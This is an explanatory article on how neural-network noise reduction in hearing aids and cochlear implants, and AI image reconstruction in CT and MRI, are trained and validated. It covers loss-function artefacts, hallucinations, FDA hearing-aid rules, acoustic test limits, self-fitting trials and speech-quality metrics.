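# Validating AI signal processing in hearing aids, cochlear implants and medical image reconstruction

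## What the AI does in these devices and how training can mislead it

Hearing aids, cochlear implants and medical scanners all convert physical measurements into a form a person can use: louder sound, electrical pulses on the hearing nerve, or a picture of the inside of the body. For decades, engineers wrote the conversion rules by hand. Manufacturers now use deep neural networks for part of the conversion. These are programs with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are learned from examples.

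Some 400 million people have hearing loss serious enough to need a hearing aid, according to *Helping People Hear Better with "Smart" Hearing Devices* (Goehring and Monaghan, 2022), and many of them struggle in noisy restaurants even with good devices. In imaging, the appeal of AI is a shorter MRI scan or a lower dose of X-rays. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has allowed more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices onto the market, most of them for radiology, according to *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, by FDA staff scientists Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026).

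Validating one of these devices means collecting evidence that it does its job. This is harder for neural networks than for hand-written rules because nobody chose in detail what the network does. Training found settings that earned a good score on a measure that only roughly matches what the user needs. Some of the resulting errors sound or look fine, and the central question in validating these devices is whether the tests that regulators require catch them.

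### The three signal chains

A hearing aid's microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, a chip modifies the signal, and a small loudspeaker plays the result into the ear canal. One stage of the chip's processing is DNN noise reduction, which uses a deep neural network to remove background sound. The chip first cuts the signal into short frames and measures each frame's strength in each frequency band. The network uses these values to compute a mask, a set of numbers, one per band, that are close to 1 where speech dominates and close to 0 where noise does. The chip multiplies each band by its number (a value of 0.1 turns a band down by 20 decibels), amplifies the result to suit the user's hearing loss and converts it back into sound.

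The Phonak Audéo Sphere, a commercial hearing aid, works this way. *Electromyographic responses of the auriculomotor system during effortful listening* (Schroeer, Biehl and colleagues, 2026) describes its network, which has 4.5 million parameters and was trained on 22 million sound samples. The network takes in a spectrum of 64 frequencies and puts out a 64-frequency mask, independently in each ear. The research group included staff of Sonova, Phonak's parent company.

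Masks can't turn down noise without also turning down any speech in the same frequency band at the same moment, because they apply one number to both. The processing must also be fast. *Hearing Smarter* (Hanegan, Andos and colleagues, 2026), a review of 46 studies of AI for hearing aids, puts the tolerable delay at 5 to 10 milliseconds, beyond which users start to notice echo and an odd colouring of their own voice. Only 10 of the 46 models met that limit outright, and two ran inside the hearing aid itself.

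A cochlear implant is for people whose hearing loss is too severe for amplification. The outer part picks up and analyses sound. A surgeon places the inner part, a row of electrodes, in the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. Tahmasebi and Nogueira (2026), in *Speech and music source separation for cochlear implant users*, set out the steps of ACE, one of the most widely used coding strategies:

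1. The processor samples the sound 16,000 times a second and evens out its level.
2. A filter bank splits the sound into bands, typically 22, one per electrode.
3. For each band the processor keeps the envelope, the slow rise and fall in strength, and drops the fine vibration underneath.
4. In each cycle it selects typically 8 of the 22 bands, as a rule the strongest.
5. It compresses their envelopes and fits them into the user's own electrical range, between the faintest current that the user can hear and the strongest that is still comfortable.

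The resulting values set the size of electrical pulses. *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first Century* explains that these pulses go to the electrodes one after another because simultaneous pulses on neighbouring electrodes would interact.

Researchers have put networks at two places in this chain. A front-end network cleans the audio before coding starts. In the design Tahmasebi and Nogueira call end-to-end, the network replaces part of the coding and produces the compressed band values directly. A small error can have a larger effect later in the chain. If a band of leftover noise comes out stronger than a band of speech, it can take the speech band's place among the eight, and the speech in the dropped band never reaches the nerve.

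In medical imaging, the network works from noisy or incomplete scanner data. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray gets through the body from many angles. The traditional method, filtered back projection, sharpens the profile from each angle with a filter and spreads it back across the image along the direction it came from, so that structures appear where the profiles from all the angles agree. The method assumes noise-free measurements, as *Application of Deep Learning Algorithm–Based Image Reconstruction* points out, and the image gets grainier as the dose falls. A CT network learns to turn low-dose data into an estimate of the high-dose image. The low-dose half of each training pair can be simulated from a higher-dose scan, as Philips did for its Precise Image product, according to *Quantitative Evaluation of Low-Dose CT Image Quality Using Deep Learning Reconstruction*. *Low-Dose CT in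 the Age of Artificial Intelligence* notes that many such networks balance agreement with the measured data against what they have learned about how an image looks.

MRI makes that balance explicit. The scanner does not record an image. It records k-space, the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to the image, and a Fourier transform converts one into the other. Filling k-space takes time, so accelerated scans skip part of it. At fourfold acceleration three quarters of the samples are missing, and the plain conversion gives aliasing, overlapping copies of the anatomy. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, write the repair as a search for the image m that minimises

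‖d − Am‖² + λΨ(m)

Here d is the measured data and A is the operation by which the scanner turns an image into data. The first term penalises images that contradict the measurements. With most of k-space missing, many different images fit the measurements, so the second term uses a prior, Ψ, to penalise images that do not look like real anatomy, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Engineers used to write Ψ by hand. A network learns it from earlier scans, so it fills in whatever the scanner did not measure in this patient with what was typical of other people.

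### Training by a loss function

Training needs examples with known answers. For a hearing device, developers mix clean speech with recorded noise, run the mixture through the network and compare the output with the clean original. For MRI, they remove part of the data from a fully sampled scan, have the network reconstruct the image from the rest and compare the result with the full image. The comparison must produce a single number, called the loss. An automatic procedure then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

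A common choice is the mean squared error. In lightly simplified notation, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, give it as

L(Θ) = (1/J) Σⱼ ‖F(gⱼ; Θ) − tⱼ‖²

where gⱼ is a noisy image, tⱼ the clean target, F the network with parameters Θ, and J the number of examples. Subtract the target from the output at each pixel, square the differences, add them up, and average over the examples. The formula contains nothing about lesions, or about words.

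For example, a patch of 100 pixels might contain healthy tissue with brightness 50 and a tiny one-pixel lesion with brightness 60. Output A is grainy, with every pixel too bright or too dark by 2, and shows the lesion at 58. Output B is a smooth 50 everywhere.

| Output | Squared error, 99 tissue pixels | Squared error, lesion pixel | Mean over 100 pixels | The lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 × 4 = 396 | 4 | 4 | visible, 58 against 48 to 52 |
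| B | 0 | 100 | 1 | gone |

B's loss is a quarter of A's, although anyone looking for lesions would want A. The two outputs would tie if the lesion covered four pixels, and the loss would favour A at nine, so the problem mainly affects small features. The network can also dim a spot instead of keeping or deleting it. Suppose the noisy data leave a one-in-ten chance that a bright pixel is a lesion. The value with the lowest expected squared error is then 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 50 = 51, which makes the lesion too faint to see. The same arithmetic applies to sound, with cells of time and frequency in place of pixels. A vowel fills many cells with a lot of energy, while the final "s" that separates "cats" from "cat" fills a few with very little.

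Li and colleagues found this pattern in simulated nuclear-medicine images. Their best denoising networks cut the root mean squared error from 75 to about 11 and raised SSIM, a computed score of how closely an image matches a reference, from 0.37 to 0.95. Deeper networks scored better on both. But detection algorithms looking for a faint spot did worse on the denoised images than on the noisy ones, and the performance of the most capable algorithm dropped further as the denoising network got deeper. Detection worsened most for small spots and did not worsen significantly for the widest spot, which Li and colleagues attributed to a loss function that treats every pixel equally. The spot had a known shape and location, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a hospital scanner, but the mechanism does because it depends only on the loss function.

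Developers know that squared error is a crude guide. Diehl, Singer and colleagues (2023) trained their network on it in *Restoring speech intelligibility for hearing aid users with deep learning*, but acknowledged that it reflects human perception poorly. So they trained a second network on roughly 100,000 listener ratings to predict how good a clip would sound, and used its predictions to choose among candidate designs. Other developers put a metric directly into the loss, such as SSIM for images or PESQ, a telephone-quality score, for speech. All of these are perceptual proxies, which are measures that stand in for real benefit. They can be formulas that imitate human judgement or people's ratings of how good something sounds or looks.

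### Optimization artefacts and other errors

A proxy may track what users need quite well for the kinds of output its designers had in mind, but training pushes the output toward whatever scores higher, including kinds of output they never considered. *The PESQetarian* (2024) observes that PESQ was not developed to judge speech enhancement, so a network trained on it can produce distortions the metric was never meant to penalise. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) cites Goodhart's law here, the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

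An optimization artefact is a systematic error that arises because the model was trained to improve a score that stands in for what the user needs. The vanished lesion in output B is an example. Ordinary distortion comes from physics or hand-written design, as with an overdriven loudspeaker or the aliasing from skipped MRI samples, and would occur whatever loss function was used in training. Random error varies between recordings or scans and averages out over repeats, whereas an optimization artefact recurs in the same direction.

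Failure on unfamiliar data is easier to confuse with an optimization artefact. Goehring and Monaghan found that their networks helped less with voices and noises that were not in the training set, and the obvious remedy is more varied training data. More data does little for an optimization artefact, because the training score still rewards it. But the two problems can make each other worse. A rare kind of lesion adds little to the average loss because it appears in few training images, and its small size reduces that contribution further.

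The cleanest way to identify an optimization artefact is to train the same network twice on the same data with different losses and see which errors change. De Oliveira and colleagues did this for speech, with and without a PESQ term in the loss. An outside evaluator of a finished product can rarely do the same because the manufacturer holds the training code and data, so the evaluator usually has to rely on tests of the output.

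### Hallucinations

The user of a device sees only the output, not the cause of an error. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), written by FDA staff scientists, therefore defines a hallucination by how it appears, as a plausible error. A hallucination is impactful if it harms the device's performance at its task and benign if it has no significant effect. An error that is obvious, or that the user can trace to a known fault of the equipment, is not a hallucination, however much damage it does. A hallucination may add false detail or remove real detail. Plausibility depends on the observer. An error that fools a patient may not fool a specialist, though Granstedt and colleagues expect some errors to fool specialists too. A benign hallucination can also become impactful later if someone uses the same output to make another decision.

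Most of clinicians' safeguards against bad images depend on noticing that the image is bad. A radiologist who sees streaks knows roughly what caused them and how far to trust the rest of the image. One who thinks a smoothing filter has blurred a lesion can switch the filter off. A plausible error gives the radiologist no reason to do either. Granstedt and colleagues show a CT image that a network enlarged from a version with a quarter of the resolution. It contains two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features that do not exist, and the mistake is evident only when the image is compared with the reference, which a clinic would not have. A network could therefore make fewer serious errors than the method it replaced and still leave patients worse off, because more of its errors go unnoticed. Granstedt and colleagues write about images and text, but the definition also suits sound, since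 a listener who hears a clean sentence with one consonant missing has no original to compare it with.

Better losses would not eliminate all hallucinations. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) prove that hallucinations can come from the incomplete data themselves. If two patients, one with a small lesion and one without, have scans with nearly identical measurements, a stable method has to return nearly the same picture for both, so the picture is wrong for one of them. The paper's theorems show that a false detail can transfer from one image to another only if it barely changes the measurements, and that a method that reproduces the first image too accurately will transfer it. The paper also distinguishes hallucination from instability, where a little measurement noise changes the output a lot, and from volatility, where quality varies widely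 between similar images.

Some errors are both optimization artefacts and hallucinations, but others are only one of the two. An optimization artefact that the user hears as an obvious buzz is not a hallucination. A lesion that the network wrongly inferred from missing data is a hallucination, but the choice of loss may not have caused it. Errors that are both are the hardest to catch, because training rewards them and they look right.

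### What processing can and cannot add

Information theory puts a ceiling on all of this. Let y be the fact of interest (lesion or no lesion, which word the speaker said), x the measured data, and z an output computed from x. The data-processing inequality, as Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, state it, is

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Processing cannot increase what the data reveal about the truth. An ideal observer, one that knows the exact statistics of the problem and uses them perfectly, makes no fewer mistakes with z than with x. Delfino and colleagues put the clinical version plainly: AI by itself cannot add patient-specific information to an image.

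Noise reduction can therefore help only because users are not ideal observers. Turgeman and Tirer prove that processing can help even a very good observer. Their classifier learns the average of each of two classes from N examples per class and assigns a new case to the nearer average. It becomes ideal with unlimited examples, but for any finite N there is a processing step that lowers its error rate by discarding dimensions of the data that hold only noise. With 10 examples per class, 1,000 measurements per case and a class separation of 4 on their scale, their formula gives an error rate of about 30%. Reducing the 1,000 measurements to 100, without losing the direction in which the classes differ, lowers the error rate to about 10%, which is still above the ideal observer's 2.3%.

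In theory, processing can help imperfect observers, but testing is needed to show whether it helps a particular user. It has clearly helped people with hearing loss, who are far from ideal observers. Diehl and colleagues tested 16 hearing-impaired people, who wore their own hearing aids, with sentences in noise. A network running on a laptop lowered the signal-to-noise ratio at which they understood half the words by a median of 2.8 to 3.5 dB, depending on the noise. The evidence is less settled for readers of medical images. *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods* (2023), a study of heart scans, says only that denoising may improve human performance. In simulations by Li and colleagues, denoising helped a deliberately weak detection network but hurt the performance of stronger networks and of an algorithm designed to imitate human vision.

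### Three kinds of evidence

Delfino and colleagues sort tests of image quality into three kinds, and the same division works for sound. Computed metrics, such as PESQ or SSIM, use a formula or model to score the output, with no person involved. They are quick and repeatable, but they don't show whether the output is fit for its purpose. Ratings ask people how good something looks or sounds, often on a five-point scale. They involve real users, but an image can look good and still lack the lesion. Task-based tests measure how well people can use the output for its purpose, such as repeating words or finding a lesion. Some use a model observer, an algorithm that performs a defined detection task in place of human readers. Task-based tests come closest to measuring real benefit, but they take a lot of work, and a good result may not hold for another task or other conditions. Output B, the smooth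 patch, would score better on the metric and might well get higher ratings, but it would fail the task-based test.

The easiest evidence to collect is also the most common. Of the 46 hearing-aid studies that Hanegan and colleagues reviewed, 33 tested their models on databases or in simulation, and 20 involved no human listeners. Seventeen tested hearing-impaired people in a laboratory, and one tested them in everyday life.

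## Finding out what US rules require of a hearing aid

The evidence on a hearing aid consists of published studies and whatever the manufacturer had to show FDA. The product's legal category determines what the manufacturer had to show. FDA reviews clinical data for some categories, but for others it reviews nothing before the aid goes on sale.

### The four categories

FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as rules on labelling and manufacturing quality. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements specific to one type of device. Class III devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Air-conduction hearing aids, which send amplified sound down the ear canal, are generally in class I or II. Many class II devices need 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is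 substantially equivalent to one already on the market, known as the predicate. FDA exempts some types of device from this step.

An aid's regulatory category depends partly on how people buy it. FDA (2022), the rule that created the over-the-counter (OTC) category, defines an OTC aid as one that adults with perceived mild to moderate hearing loss can buy and adjust without a professional. "Perceived" means that the buyer needs no hearing test. An OTC aid must stay within limits on loudness, distortion, delay and several other properties. Any air-conduction aid that does not meet the OTC requirements is a prescription aid, which a seller may supply only on the order of a licensed practitioner. The OTC limits do not apply to prescription aids, but their makers must publish technical specifications.

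The requirements also depend on who chooses the settings. Traditionally, an audiologist measures the user's hearing and programs the aid to match. In a self-fitting aid, software derives the settings from the user's input. FDA decided that an OTC aid need not be self-fitting, as long as the user can control and customise it in some way.

| Category | Class | FDA review before sale | Main evidence |
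|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription aid fitted by a professional | I, or II if wireless | Usually none | Published specifications and quality records, plus radio and electrical tests if wireless |
| OTC aid that is not self-fitting | I, or II if wireless | Usually none | The same, plus compliance with the OTC limits |
| Self-fitting aid | II | 510(k) | Clinical data on self-fitting; acoustic, electrical, software and usability tests |
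| Software that turns earbuds into hearing aids | II | 510(k) | Clinical data on any self-fitting; calibration, software and usability tests |

The exemptions matter for AI because some professionally fitted aids, such as the Phonak Audéo Sphere, contain a neural network. A manufacturer can generally put a new network into such an aid without first sending FDA test results for it. FDA's quality-system rules still require the manufacturer to check its designs and document the checks. Those records stay in the company's files, available to FDA inspectors but not to outside evaluators.

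Self-fitting aids became a separate category after Bose applied in 2018 through De Novo, FDA's pathway for some low- to moderate-risk devices with no legally marketed predecessor. FDA's *Classification of the Self-Fitting Air-Conduction Hearing Aid* put the new type in class II. According to the trade magazine Hearing Review, FDA could have exempted later products from 510(k) but decided it needed to review them. FDA still clears self-fitting aids through 510(k), including one from Jabra in June 2026.

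FDA (2024) created the software category for Apple's Hearing Aid Feature, which runs on an iPhone and AirPods Pro 2 earbuds. FDA (2025) cleared software from the eyewear company Luxottica in the same category, and Samsung's software followed on 31 July 2026. The special controls require performance data on how the user customises the device, and the data must be clinical if the device is self-fitting. The manufacturer must also show that the output is calibrated, that people can set up the device from the instructions alone, and that the software has safeguards against the failure of any component, including signal processing.

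A neural network that deletes quiet consonants has not necessarily failed in that sense, because it may be doing what its training rewarded. The 2024 order lists three risks to health: too much sound, too little amplification, and missed or delayed medical treatment because of poor design or misuse. Someone could stretch "too little amplification" to cover a consonant that the processing removed, but the order does not require anyone to look for such losses.

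Anyone judging a particular product can start with FDA's online database. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* entry for Samsung, for example, gives the decision date, the clinical trial number and a link to a summary of the evidence. An exempt aid has no such entry. If it is an OTC aid, its user brochure must list the measured acoustic values and summarise any studies the maker ran to support the aid's performance.

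### The acoustic limits and their test signals

To check an OTC aid against the limits, a tester connects it to a coupler, plays a signal into the aid's microphone and measures the output. The coupler is usually a 2-cubic-centimetre cavity that stands in for the ear canal. FDA takes the method for bandwidth and smoothness from ANSI/CTA-2051, an American standard for personal sound amplifiers. Manufacturers also use ANSI/ASA S3.22, the American standard for measuring hearing aids. Standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) matter here mainly for electrical safety.

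| Property | Limit | Test conditions | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum output | 111 dB SPL, or 117 with input-controlled compression on | A 90 dB SPL pure tone, volume full on | Discomfort and further hearing damage |
| Distortion | 5% harmonic distortion plus noise | A 500 Hz tone or pulsed noise, volume full on | Harsh sound from frequencies that the aid adds |
| Self-generated noise | 32 dBA | Any processing that hides the noise switched off | Constant hiss |
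| Delay | 15 milliseconds | Any method repeatable to within 1.5 milliseconds | Echo, especially of the wearer's own voice |
| Bandwidth | From 250 Hz or lower to 5,000 Hz or higher | ANSI/CTA-2051 | Loss of low or high speech sounds |
| Smoothness | No single peak more than 12 dB above the bands around it | ANSI/CTA-2051 | Shrillness or ringing at one pitch |

dB SPL is a scale of sound pressure, and dBA is a version weighted towards the pitches that people hear best. Input-controlled compression reduces amplification as the incoming sound gets louder. The FDA allows a higher maximum output for hearing aids that have it switched on.

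The limits appear unchanged since 2022. FDA's 2024 decision summary for Apple, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces as *Hearing Aid Feature (HAF)*, lists the same limits beside Apple's measurements. Samsung reported compliance with the same regulation in the summary that FDA (2026) published with its clearance letter. Samsung's maximum output was 111.9 dB SPL, which passes only because of the 117 dB allowance, while Apple's was about 106 dB SPL. Both companies measured distortion of no more than 1% and a delay of about 3 milliseconds, well within the limits.

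These tests suit faults in amplifiers and loudspeakers. Distortion is a good example of what they leave out. In simplified form, the tester calculates

distortion = √(h₂² + h₃² + … + n²) / h₁

where h₁ is the strength of the output at the frequency of the test tone, h₂ and h₃ are the strengths at two and three times that frequency, and n is the remaining noise. An overdriven loudspeaker turns a 500 Hz tone into a mixture of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 Hz, and the ratio rises. If a noise-reduction network mistakes the tone for noise and its mask turns that band down by 20 dB, the tone comes out quieter, but nothing new appears at 1,000 or 1,500 Hz. The rule also tells the tester to adjust the input until the output reaches a set level, which makes up for the lost 20 dB. An aid could therefore pass the distortion test while removing sounds that the wearer needs.

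Testing the output limit can't reveal deleted speech either, because deletion only makes the output quieter. For self-generated noise, FDA requires the tester to disable features such as auto-muting, which silences the output when little sound is coming in, evidently because an aid could otherwise score well by muting its hiss during the test. On a natural reading of the rule, the tester would switch off DNN noise reduction for this measurement too.

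The limit on delay is the only one that directly constrains a neural network, because a larger network generally needs more computing time. But that limit, 15 milliseconds, is above the 5 to 10 milliseconds that Hanegan and colleagues describe as tolerable.

### Speech played in quiet

Using speech as the test signal does not solve the problem if the speech has no noise in it. Audiologists often check a fitting with the International Speech Test Signal (ISTS), which the IEC specifies for measuring hearing-aid processing. The ISTS consists of short pieces of recordings of women speaking six languages, spliced together. It has the rhythm and frequency content of speech but is mostly unintelligible.

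Folkeard, Ashkanichenarlogh and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deep Neural Network Implementation on Speech Recognition, Listening Effort*, used this signal in a pilot for their trial of the Phonak Audéo Sphere. They set up four programs in the aid, all with the same amplification:

- no noise processing, with microphones that pick up sound from all directions
- conventional noise reduction with directional microphones
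- DNN noise reduction with microphones that pick up sound from all directions
- DNN noise reduction with directional microphones

They then played the ISTS in quiet at 65 dB SPL, roughly the level of conversation. The frequency-gain response (the amplification at each frequency) was the same in all four programs.

This is the correct result for a noise reducer, which should leave every band alone when the input contains only speech. It also let the researchers, some of whom work for Phonak's parent company, attribute any later difference between programs to the noise processing rather than to a difference in loudness. Differences did appear in the main experiment, where 20 hearing-aid users listened to speech with equally strong noise.

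The same measurement is nearly useless for validating the network. An audiologist who checks the fitting in quiet learns whether the amplification suits the user's hearing loss, but gets the same curve with the network on or off. A frequency response is also an average over many seconds of sound, so a network that occasionally cut off a final "s" would barely change it.

### What the self-fitting trials compared

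The FDA requires clinical data for every self-fitting product, and clinical trials use speech-in-noise tests. But the trials behind the Bose, MDHearing, Apple and Samsung products were designed to test whether users can set up the aid about as well as a professional can.

Each trial compared people who fitted their own hearing aids with people who had professional help. Most aimed to show non-inferiority, meaning that self-fitting is not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. Most outcomes came from questionnaires. The Abbreviated Profile of Hearing Aid Benefit (APHAB) measures how often people report trouble in everyday listening situations, with and without the aid. The SSQ12 has 12 questions on speech, the location of sounds and sound quality, and the International Outcome Inventory for Hearing Aids (IOI-HA) includes questions on use and satisfaction.

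| Product and year of decision | People | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bose, 2018 | 75 | Blind choice between own and audiologist's settings | Self-fitting users preferred their own |
| MDHearing, 2022 | 64 | APHAB and SSQ12 | Similar benefit in both groups |
| Apple, 2024 | 118 | IOI-HA score | 25.5 self-fitted, 26.6 professional; margin 3 |
| Samsung, 2026 | 103 | APHAB benefit | 16.6 self-fitted, 15.6 professional; margin 9.9 |

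Bose began with a laboratory study of 50 people using a simulated aid, according to Innolitics' *Bose Hearing Aid*, a copy of FDA's decision summary. The amplification they chose differed by an average of 5 dB from what NAL-NL2, a standard fitting formula, would prescribe. In the second study, an audiologist fitted all 75 people with a prototype. For the next month, one group kept the audiologist's settings, with limited controls, and the other used Bose's app to find its own. The main outcome, a perceptual proxy, was which settings people thought sounded better.

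The aid had several kinds of noise reduction, but Bose did not have to show that they worked. The table of acoustic tests lists noise reduction among the features that the company had to report, with no pass mark.

Innolitics' *MDHearingAid app, MDHearingAid Smart hearing aids*, a copy of the 510(k) file, shows how MDHearing dealt with the differences between its aid and the predicate, which was Bose's. The two products reduced noise in different ways. MDHearing wrote that the differences "do not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness" and that its bench and clinical tests supported equivalence, and FDA cleared the aid. In the clinical trial, MDHearing randomly assigned 32 people to each group and gave everyone the same model for a month. But the trial did not compare the two kinds of noise reduction with each other, or noise reduction with none.

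Apple also used the same hardware, AirPods Pro, for both groups. The professionally fitted group scored 1.17 points higher on the IOI-HA (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 2.39), which is within the margin of 3. The self-fitting group scored about 1.5 points higher at the largest of the three sites and about 3 points lower at the other two. Differences in age, sex, hearing loss or wearing time did not explain this variation, which FDA did not consider clinically significant.

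Samsung's result was even closer, at about one point in favour of self-fitting. The published summary does not name the device the clinician-fitted group wore.

None of these designs can show whether noise reduction helps or harms. Suppose that amplification adds 20 points on some scale of benefit, professional fitting adds 1 more, and noise reduction takes away 3 by removing bits of speech. The self-fitted group then averages 17 and the professional group 18. If noise reduction instead adds 3 points, the averages are 23 and 24. The trial tests the difference between the groups, which is 1 point either way. In practice, the groups may not get exactly the same noise reduction, since MDHearing's app let users adjust its strength, but even that trial's design didn't include a group without it.

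All four trials also included QuickSIN, a short test in which people repeat sentences while the background babble gets stronger. None found a meaningful difference in QuickSIN results between self-fitting and professional fitting. Bose and MDHearing reported the results as a benefit score, which MDHearing calculated by comparing each person's results with and without the aid. Such a comparison could reveal an aid that made speech in noise harder to understand overall. But it can't separate the effects of noise reduction, amplification and directional microphones, so a gain from one could hide a loss from another.

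Apple's measurements suggest that these outcomes are also fairly insensitive. Microphones in the ear canal showed that the self-fitted group received more amplification at every frequency tested, by as much as 4.7 dB at 4,000 Hz, which matters for consonants. Yet the two groups showed no difference in speech understanding on QuickSIN. If the test doesn't detect the effect of several decibels of extra amplification, it probably won't detect the effect of an occasional missing consonant either.

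### Changing the noise reduction after clearance

A manufacturer can agree with FDA on a predetermined change control plan, which lists future modifications and the tests for each. It can then make those changes without a new 510(k). Apple's plan covers changes to amplification, including programs for particular environments. Samsung's plan also covers the noise-suppression algorithm. Samsung may change the algorithm's filters, the length of the sound frames it processes and the weights it gives to different sound inputs.

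The changes on Samsung's list seem to be adjustments to conventional filters, and the summary doesn't describe the algorithm as a neural network. The plan still shows what kind of evidence FDA accepts for noise reduction. Before releasing a change, Samsung must check the software and measure the earbuds in a test box and on a dummy head and torso. The modified version must match the original in total delay and how much it improves the SNR, the ratio of speech to noise. The plan does not call for tests with listeners. It requires a check of speech quality when Samsung modifies the feedback canceller, which prevents whistling, but lists no such check for noise suppression.

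SNR can improve even when a filter deletes part of a word. Suppose someone says "cats" in noise, and the vowel has 100 units of energy against 1 unit of noise, while the "s" has 1 unit against 4 of noise. Overall there are 101 units of speech and 5 of noise, an SNR of about 13 dB. A filter that silences everything during the "s" leaves 100 units of speech and 1 of noise, which raises the SNR to 20 dB but turns the word into "cat". Samsung may measure SNR in a way that penalises such deletions, but the public summary doesn't give the formula.

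### How much testing would be proportionate

FDA has good reasons to require little. It wrote in the 2022 rule that an estimated 30 million people in the United States have hearing loss, that only about a fifth of those who could benefit from a hearing aid seek one, and that high cost is one of the barriers. Studies have linked hearing-aid use to less depression and less cognitive decline, so keeping aids expensive may also do harm. FDA estimated that the OTC rule would save consumers an average of $63 million a year and cost manufacturers about $1 million. It also counted 105 manufacturers with about eight products each. Running a listening trial for each product, and repeating it whenever the software changed, would be a heavy burden, particularly for small firms.

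The physical risk is also low once the aid's maximum output is limited. The investigators in the four trials attributed no harmful events to the device. A wearer who dislikes the sound can take the aid out.

The evidence also fits the indication for use, the stated purpose for which FDA reviewed the device. Apple's and Samsung's products are intended to amplify sound for adults with perceived mild to moderate hearing loss. Neither indication includes understanding speech in noise, so FDA had no such claim to check. FDA considered the Apple earbuds' other audio functions only as far as they might affect the hearing-aid function, according to Innolitics' copy of the decision summary.

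However, people buy hearing aids to follow conversations. In a survey that Folkeard and colleagues cite, 82% of users were satisfied with their aids overall, but only 70% with how well they heard conversation in background noise. Manufacturers developed DNN noise reduction for that situation, but Folkeard and colleagues caution that such processing may distort the speech as well as remove the noise. The argument from low risk is stronger for faults that a wearer can hear than for hallucinations, because a wearer who misses a deleted consonant may blame the speaker or their own hearing.

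A separate trial for every algorithm would be hard to justify on this evidence, but a small addition to the self-fitting trials would not be. The companies that ran those trials already had dozens of people in a sound booth repeating sentences in noise. Testing the same people again with noise reduction switched off, using new sentences and a random order, would have shown whether the feature helped them. Folkeard and colleagues calculated that 19 participants were enough to detect a 5-point change in the percentage of words understood when each person tried every setting. QuickSIN is a shorter test and might need more people, but the smallest of the four trials had 64.

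FDA does not require a trial for professionally fitted aids, so their manufacturers have no required trial to extend. The cheapest check would be to play speech in noise to the aid, record its output and score the recording by computer. This is useful only if the score falls when speech is missing from the recording.

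## Scoring processed speech with computed metrics

A computer can score a recording of a hearing aid's output in seconds, without test subjects. Developers use these scores to guide their work on noise reducers, although FDA's limits for over-the-counter aids don't include any. The metrics that matter most here are SI-SDR, STOI, PESQ and HASPI. Each compares the processed recording with a clean recording of the same speech. An evaluator has that clean recording when playing known sentences to an aid in a laboratory, but not when the aid is processing a conversation in a restaurant.

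### How the four metrics work

SI-SDR, the scale-invariant signal-to-distortion ratio, is the simplest. It compares the two waveforms sample by sample:

SI-SDR = 10 log₁₀( ‖αs‖² / ‖ŝ − αs‖² ), where α = ⟨ŝ, s⟩ / ‖s‖²

Here s is the clean speech, ŝ is the output, and ‖ ‖² is the energy of a signal, the sum of its squared samples. The factor α scales the clean speech to best match the output, so changing the output's overall volume doesn't change the score. Any remaining difference counts as distortion, whether it is leftover noise, an added buzz or missing speech.

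That makes SI-SDR stricter than a plain SNR, but it still weights every error by its energy. The noisy "cats" has 101 units of speech energy and 5 of noise, so the unprocessed recording scores about 13 dB, the same as its SNR. Silencing the "s" leaves 1 unit of noise under the vowel and about 1 unit of missing speech, which raises SI-SDR to about 17 dB and plain SNR to 20 dB. SI-SDR penalizes the lost consonant but still ranks "cat" above the noisy "cats".

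SI-SDR also penalises harmless changes. Because α is one number for the whole signal, a hearing aid's extra amplification of some frequencies counts as distortion. The metric is better suited to testing a noise-reduction network on its own than a finished hearing aid.

STOI, short-time objective intelligibility, aims to predict how much speech people understand. It splits both recordings into 15 frequency bands, takes the envelope of each band and cuts the envelopes into overlapping segments of about 0.4 seconds. In slightly simplified form, it then computes a correlation for each band and segment:

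r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where x and y are the clean and processed envelopes, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. The score is the average of all the correlations. A value near 1 means that the output rises and falls as the clean speech does.

A correlation does not depend on the signal's overall level. If a mask turns a high-frequency band down by 20 dB for a whole segment, every processed value in that band shrinks to a tenth but the correlation stays the same, even though a wearer with high-frequency hearing loss may no longer hear the band. Averaging also hides short losses. An "s" that lasts 0.1 seconds and occupies five bands in a three-second sentence affects only about 6% of the averaged values.

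STOI does only slightly better when it scores one word at a time. Huckvale (2025), in *Word-level intelligibility model for the third Clarity Prediction Challenge*, compared word-by-word STOI values with 128,603 responses from 26 hearing-impaired listeners, who got 63% of the words right. The correlation was 0.52. Listeners had particular trouble with short, fairly uncommon words that resemble many others, such as "sigh", "raid" and "pose". Comparing sound waves can't account for this difficulty, which depends on which other words exist.

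PESQ, Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality, predicts a rating instead of a number of words. The International Telecommunication Union standardised it in 2001 for telephone networks. The algorithm has five steps:

1. It matches the two recordings in level and lines them up in time.
2. It converts both into a representation that imitates how the ear registers pitch and loudness.
3. It measures the differences between them, called disturbances.
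4. It adds these up over frequency and time.
5. It maps the total onto the five-point scale of a mean opinion score, the average rating that a panel of listeners would give.

PESQ has no model of hearing loss. The International Telecommunication Union replaced it with POLQA in 2011 and has since withdrawn the PESQ standard. Speech enhancement researchers still use PESQ as their default measure, partly because free code is easy to find and quick to run.

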